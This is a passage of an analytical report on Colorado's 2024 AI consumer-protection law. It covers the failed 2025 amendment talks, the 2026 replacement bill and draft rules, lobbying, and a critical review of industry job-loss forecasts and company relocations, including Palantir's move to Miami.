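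The sponsors blamed the largest technology companies. Rodriguez told the Senate that the industry had decided overnight that it would rather return to the 2024 law, as Wilson reported in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*. Titone said the companies "did not want to come to the table." Representatives of those companies had complained the day before that they had been shut out of the talks, according to KUNC's *Democrats are finalizing deal on tweaks to Colorado's first-in-the-nation law regulating AI* (2025).

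Both sides agree that the deal collapsed over liability. Rodriguez's account is too narrow, though, because the Colorado Chamber objected as well as the big technology companies. Vendors reasonably complained about having to pay when a customer misused their software. But Simon reports that Rodriguez tried to withdraw the liability amendment and the deal still collapsed, so liability may not have been the only obstacle.

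Lawmakers settled for a delay, and Titone took her name off the bill. Simon called the outcome a sign of the law's resilience, because opponents had gained only four months. Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society thought, correctly as it turned out, that the delay gave industry another session to weaken or repeal the law (Oduro (2025), in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*).

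### Did industry want more time or no law?

After SB 25-318 failed, Titone accused the technology industry of being "more interested in trying to get the law to go away altogether." In the same article by Richard, the Colorado Technology Association answered that it needed time to resolve its concerns.

Titone was right about part of the industry, since Caruso and the national Consumer Technology Association openly wanted repeal. The Colorado Technology Association's own proposals from December 2024 would have weakened the act but kept its basic structure, so the charge against it is unproven. Still, the association repeatedly preferred delay to the deal on offer. It had some good reasons, because the attorney general hadn't written the rules and school officials also said they couldn't be ready by February. But it must have known that waiting also improved its bargaining position.

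### The 2026 work group

Governor Polis tried again with a new work group, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* dates to October 2025. Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that the Colorado Chamber had recommended the group and that the group's meetings were not fully public. The group's March draft became SB 26-189 almost unchanged.

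Two members who had been on opposite sides in August testified for the bill. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who had supported SB 4, told senators that all sides had made concessions and warned them against upsetting the balance. Furman said the agreement showed what was possible "when you put the right people in the room."

SB 26-189 favored vendors on liability, the issue that had broken the August deal, by making each company liable only for its own share of the fault. Rodriguez won a smaller point on the time companies have to cure a violation. The draft had given them up to 90 days, which Rodriguez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card." The bill shortened the period to 60 days and set an end date for the right to cure.

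Rodriguez told Axios that the bill struck "an appropriate balance" (*Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules*, 2026). Days later, the senator told a committee that it was "not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that," and blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent, but also cited the Trump administration's opposition to state AI rules. By then Weiser had agreed not to enforce the 2024 law while xAI's lawsuit was on hold, so the law's supporters had little left to bargain with. Fox's support shows that at least one consumer advocate accepted the compromise under those conditions, but it does not show that consumer groups thought it was as good as the original.

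### Lobbyists and money

Rodriguez gave no figure for the spending. Axios' *Capitol Pulse* (2024) explains that the often-cited $69.6 million is what all Colorado lobbyists earned on all issues in the 2023–24 fiscal year. That total includes payments from oil and gas companies and environmental groups.

The number of lobbyists is better documented. Simon quotes an Axios Denver count of roughly 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's special-session bill for more than 100 companies and organizations. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, attributed all 150 to the technology industry, which overstates the industry's share because the clients included health care companies.

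The register for SB 25-318, in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), shows a similar mix. It lists Amazon and Google, but also hospitals, banks, rural schools, county governments and Consumer Reports. It records clients' positions but not what they paid. The table compares some of these positions with the same clients' positions on the original bill.

| Client | 2024 act | SB 25-318 |
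|---|---|---|
| Colorado Technology Association | Seeking amendments | Opposed |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Seeking amendments | Seeking amendments |
| Consumer Technology Association (national) | Opposed | Seeking amendments |
| Google | Seeking amendments | Seeking amendments |
| Cigna (health insurer) | Monitoring | Supported |
| Consumer Reports | Supported | Monitoring |

The Colorado Technology Association took a harder line on the bill that loosened the law than on the original. The national association did the opposite, and Cigna supported the looser version. Business clearly had far more lobbyists than the consumer groups. It is harder to say whether money decided the result, because the governor, the attorney general and the federal government also wanted the law changed.

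### The October 2026 rules

The argument over timing continued after the replacement passed. The US Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. If the attorney general finishes on schedule, that would delay the duties in those rules until about January 2028, nearly two years after the start date in the 2024 act. As alternatives, Crenshaw suggested a grace period or staged deadlines.

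The dispute over "substantial factor" also came back, now about when software "materially influences" a decision. If the Denver recruiter looks at a low score and rejects the applicant, the draft rules presume that the score influenced the decision, because the recruiter reviewed it and the outcome matched. The employer can rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

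Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and would cover a recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently. That will sometimes happen, but the presumption addresses the problem the thirteen groups raised in 2024, because an employer can't exempt itself just by asserting that a human decided. It also puts the burden of proof on the employer, which has the records.

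The US Chamber also wanted companies to disclose categories of data sources rather than name data brokers, and to keep the scores confidential. EPIC and its allies called the draft a positive step, but Kara Williams, an EPIC lawyer, testified that many of its provisions would let companies using the software "continue to avoid responsibility."

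## Did the law cost Colorado companies, investment or jobs?

In 2024 the law's critics warned of lost investment but did not estimate how much. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) later forecast a loss in 2030 of up to 30,359 jobs from the law's effect on technology companies, and of roughly 40,000 from its effect on companies that use AI. The Common Sense Institute (2025) published the forecast on August 20, 2025, the day before senators heard testimony on SB 4. Business and community leaders founded the Institute, which describes itself as "a leading voice for free enterprise."

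### From $50 million to 30,359 jobs

The Institute used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. The user enters a change, such as lower investment or higher costs, and the model estimates how that change would affect jobs and output. The model doesn't test whether the change is realistic, so the results depend mainly on the user's assumptions.

The first assumption was a fall in venture capital, and the Institute worked it out like this:

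1. REMI projects that Colorado's economy will grow by $28 billion in 2026.
2. Colorado attracts $10,426 of venture capital for every $1 million of economic output, so that growth should bring in about $292 million of extra venture investment.
3. A study of Europe's privacy law found that venture deals fell by at least 17%. A 17% cut to $292 million removes about $50 million.
4. With that investment gone, and similar cuts in later years, the model shows 328 fewer jobs in 2030 and $61 million less output.

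These are jobs that are never created, not layoffs, and they are very few compared with the 22,100 jobs Colorado added in 2024. The Institute was cautious in applying the 17% only to the growth in venture investment, not to the total.

The Institute then used a larger figure from the same European study, which had found that startups raised 39.6% less in an average deal. This gave an estimate of 764 fewer jobs, which the Institute called the more likely scenario.

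The 30,359 figure comes from applying a cut of about 40% to the growth of Colorado's entire technology sector. The sector makes up a fifth of the state's economy, so its share of $28 billion in growth would be roughly $5.6 billion, and a 40% cut would remove about $2.2 billion in one year. But the European figure measured how much startups raised per deal, not how fast technology companies grew, and many of those companies raise no venture capital or sell nothing that affects hiring, lending or housing. The Institute's best-known number is therefore about forty times the one it got by applying the European figure to investment.

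The report's summary also mislabels $8.9 billion as lost personal income. The main text gives that amount as lost business sales and puts lost income at $4.1 billion.

### Was Europe a fair comparison?

The Institute dates the European study, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, to 2018. The privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May of that year, so the study can have covered only its first few months. Some investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators would act.

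The European law is also much broader. It applies to almost any company that handles the personal data of people in Europe, while most of Colorado's act applied only to systems that helped make consequential decisions. But an investor can avoid Colorado far more easily than the whole European Union, so a state law could have done more damage relative to its scope.

The Institute cites a second study, which found that the number of new mobile apps entering the market halved shortly after the privacy law took effect. Together the two studies make it reasonable to worry that paperwork hurts small developers, but they don't show how much Colorado would have lost. Polis signed the Colorado law in May 2024. By August 2025 the Institute could have looked at venture funding in the state since then, but it reported only that Colorado ranked fifth in the nation in 2024.

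### The 40,000 jobs, and what the forecast left out

For companies that use AI, the Institute assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors. The model then gave these losses for 2030:

| Sector | Fewer jobs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Health care | over 13,300 |
| Real estate and rental | over 11,000 |
| Financial services | nearly 10,000 |
| Insurance | nearly 2,600 |
| Education | over 1,440 |
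| Legal services | over 1,000 |

The Institute called 1% "highly conservative," but it chose the figure partly because it had so little data. The 1% applies to all of a company's costs, including wages, rent and supplies. A hospital group that spends $1 billion a year would have to spend $10 million of it on complying with the law. That seems far too high for a law whose main requirements were notices, appeals and a yearly assessment.

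A separate estimate in the same report is much lower. It covers hiring, promotion and other personnel decisions at nearly all of the state's employers. The Institute assumed that spending on human-resources technology would rise by 5% to 10%. A 10% rise came to $99.4 million a year and 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. This estimate is also a guess, but it at least starts from the kind of spending the law would have affected.

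Young and colleagues acknowledge that they generally left out the effects on consumers. If the law had stopped a screening program from rejecting tenants who would have paid their rent, both the tenants and the landlords would have gained, but the forecast excludes those gains. It therefore can't show whether the law would have been worth its cost.

### How the estimate grew to 713,000

The US Chamber of Commerce extended the forecast to the whole country in November 2025. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote that a 1% decline in productivity, which they said the Institute had projected for Colorado, could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 US jobs by 2030. The Institute had made no such projection. It had taken the 1% from a Florida study by the James Madison Institute, another think tank, and described that study as "based solely on an empirical assumption."

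Their lower figure is 92,000 lost jobs, which they get by assuming that small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17%. They don't explain how such a small slowdown could have so large an effect.

Crenshaw and Richards are more useful on compliance costs. They say California's new rules on automated decisions, privacy and cybersecurity will cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. That would be about 3% of revenue for a startup bringing in $500,000, a real burden, though the figure covers more than AI. They also argue that companies operating nationwide have to follow the strictest state's law "no matter where they're headquartered," which fits poorly with the claim that companies would leave Colorado to escape its law.

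### The companies that left

In April 2026 the research arm of the Colorado Chamber published a list of 98 companies that had left Colorado, cut back or chosen another state since 2019. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States* linked them to more than 13,600 jobs. The table counts the entries in the Colorado Chamber Foundation's *2025 Relocations Tracker* by year. The entries total 99 because AGC Biologics, a drug manufacturer, appears twice.

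| Year | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 |
| 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 22 |
| 2025 | 27 |

The increase since 2022 somewhat supports the view that Colorado has become less attractive, although recent departures are easier to find in news reports than old ones. But 58 of the 99 entries predate May 2024, when Polis signed the AI law. Five of the 27 entries from 2025 were headquarters moves that followed a merger or acquisition.

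None of the tracker's notes on individual companies mentions the AI law. About two thirds of the entries have no note, so the law could have played a part in some of those cases. Some notes blame other Colorado rules. The developer Koelbel cited restrictions on development, and three rural electricity suppliers from Nebraska cited the cost of Colorado regulations and rising rates. The tracker attributes Desert Harvest's departure to "new laws," but the company's explanation, quoted in Rocky Mountain Voice, was about tax thresholds.

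At least two companies on the list make AI software. Arturo, which analyzes images of property for insurers, moved to Utah in December 2024, with an estimated 60 jobs. Its product is closely related to the insurance decisions that the act covered, so it is the company on the list most likely to have moved to escape the law. However, the tracker gives no reason for the move, and Arturo would still have had to comply if insurers used its software to make decisions about Coloradans. The second company, Veritone, moved its headquarters to California, which had just finished its own rules on automated decisions. California was the second most common destination on the list, with ten companies to Texas's 21, and companies that choose it are probably not looking for the lightest regulation.

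The job total also has to be read carefully. Boom Supersonic's expansion in North Carolina accounts for 2,400 of the 13,600 jobs, but the company kept a presence in Colorado. The Colorado Sun looked into other cases. Leprino, a Denver cheesemaker listed with 600 jobs, had closed an aging plant in California and shifted the work to Texas, so Colorado lost no existing plant. Meyer Burger canceled a solar-cell factory in Colorado Springs after a major customer went bankrupt, and later closed its whole US business. Techstars moved its headquarters to New York three months before Polis signed the law, and has since begun restarting its Boulder program.

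The Chamber's data on public companies are more worrying. Between 2022 and 2025 Colorado gained 36 public-company headquarters and lost 70, a net loss of 34. Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026) reported the 70 departures, about twice the net loss. In 2024, the year the law passed, the state had a net loss of 20 headquarters, but these totals don't separate mergers from deliberate moves, or AI companies from others such as oil producers.

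### The state's reply

In response, Eve Lieberman, who runs Colorado's economic development office, told the Sun that 160 companies had chosen Colorado since 2019 with the help of the state's main job-creation tax credit, and that they were projected to create nearly 43,000 jobs. One of them, Raven Space Systems, moved its headquarters from Kansas City and plans to add 392 jobs.

The state's figure is three times the Chamber's, but the two aren't comparable. The state counts jobs that companies expect to create, and some of those companies might have come without the tax credit. The Chamber counts only the cases it could find, often without a job figure. Lieberman's other examples included RK Industries, which had moved from Denver to neighboring Aurora. Its plan for 1,200 new jobs would benefit the state, but the company was already in Colorado.

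Other figures support the business groups' view that something has gone wrong. The state lost 11,700 jobs in 2025, when local economists had expected a small gain. It was the first annual decline since 2010, apart from the pandemic. In the Chamber's latest poll, 26% of businesses said they were choosing other states over Colorado for investment, up from 17% a year earlier. After 15 years in the top ten of CNBC's ranking of states for business, Colorado fell to 11th in 2023 and 16th in 2024.

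None of this points to the AI law in particular. The job losses cover every industry, and Colorado's fall in CNBC's ranking began the year before the law passed. The state climbed back to 11th in 2025, when the law was still due to take effect. Rachel Beck, who runs the Chamber Foundation, told the Sun that businesses keep complaining about the number of bills, which they struggle to follow.

### Palantir's move to Miami

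Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, was Colorado's largest public company by market value. On February 17, 2026, after five years in Denver, it posted on X that it had moved its headquarters to Miami, but gave few details. The new address was a co-working space in Aventura, north of Miami, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026).

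Critics of the AI law soon blamed it for Palantir's move. A commentary in Rocky Mountain Voice said that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move" and quoted the company's annual report as proof. Complete Colorado called the move a "taste" of the law's consequences. Denver7, a television station, more cautiously called the law "one possible reason."

The passage they relied on is in the risk factors section of Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025. Securities rules require public companies to warn investors about important risks to their business, and Palantir's warnings run for fifty pages. In one paragraph, Palantir says that Colorado has passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems that resembles the European Union's AI Act, and it also mentions laws in California, Utah and Texas. It then warns that complying with such laws "may be difficult, onerous, and costly." The warning applies to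 all of them, and Palantir doesn't mention moving in that paragraph.

Palantir had given this warning before. The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026) found that the annual report for 2024 also mentioned the Colorado law, and Palantir was already using the same sentence about it in late 2024. The company stayed in Denver for more than a year after that.

Palantir may have had other reasons to move. Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm that just moved* pointed out that the company's filing also warned investors about protests over its contracts. Activists had repeatedly demonstrated at the Denver headquarters because of its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Listing the protests and the AI law as risk factors doesn't prove that either drove Palantir out, and taxes or its executives' preferences could have mattered more.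 The law is a weak explanation on its own, since moving would not have exempted any covered sales in Colorado.

The economic loss is also uncertain. The Common Sense Institute estimated that Colorado would lose $178 million in output if Palantir relocated 90 workers, according to The Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy* (2026). That estimate, almost $2 million per worker, depends on 90 people moving. When Denver7 asked the Institute about the AI law, its spokesperson said, "We found that 30,000 tech jobs could be lost." The Institute had assumed most of that loss by cutting the whole sector's growth by 40% in its estimate.

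### Could the law do harm before it took effect?

Colorado never enforced the 2024 act, so no company had to pay for an impact assessment under it or defend one to the attorney general. Some companies probably paid lawyers to help them prepare, but the two years between the act's signing and its replacement can't show how expensive compliance would have been. Defenders of the law also can't cite the lack of a visible exodus as proof that it would have been harmless.

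Evidence from those years can show only the effects of expectations. Industry responds to the shortage of documented cases with the sensible argument that uncertainty alone deters investment. A venture investor commits money for years, so a rule due in 2026 matters to a decision made in 2024. The damage would also be hard to see, because a list of relocations would not include a company whose founder chose Austin over Boulder from the start.

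Many executives believe that Colorado has become a riskier place to invest. PYMNTS, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, described more than 300 business leaders who argued that regulation was pushing companies to relocate. When Caruso released the April 2026 open letter, he told the Sun that investors were reacting to "the cumulative effect" of political rhetoric, legislation and the way the state and its cities were run. If he is right, the AI law was one cause among several, and replacing it would solve only part of the problem.

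The argument about uncertainty is also a problem for the Colorado Technology Association, which had asked for delay. Investors didn't know what the rules would be partly because the law's start date and contents kept changing. The association could reasonably reply that a longer wait was better than a bad law on schedule. But that assumes the requirements would have done more harm than the uncertainty, and nobody has measured what they would have cost.

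Companies also had good reason to expect a weaker law after the June 2024 promise to revise it. Investors who believed that promise had less to fear, so a law expected to last might have driven away more money than this one did.

A better test would look separately at Colorado startups that sell AI for hiring, lending, housing or insurance. It would compare changes in their funding and employment after May 2024 with changes at other Colorado technology companies and at similar startups in states such as Utah and Washington. If the law drove investors away, the startups it covered should have fallen behind both groups. If Colorado's technology companies all slowed together, housing costs or the state's general business climate would be a more likely cause.
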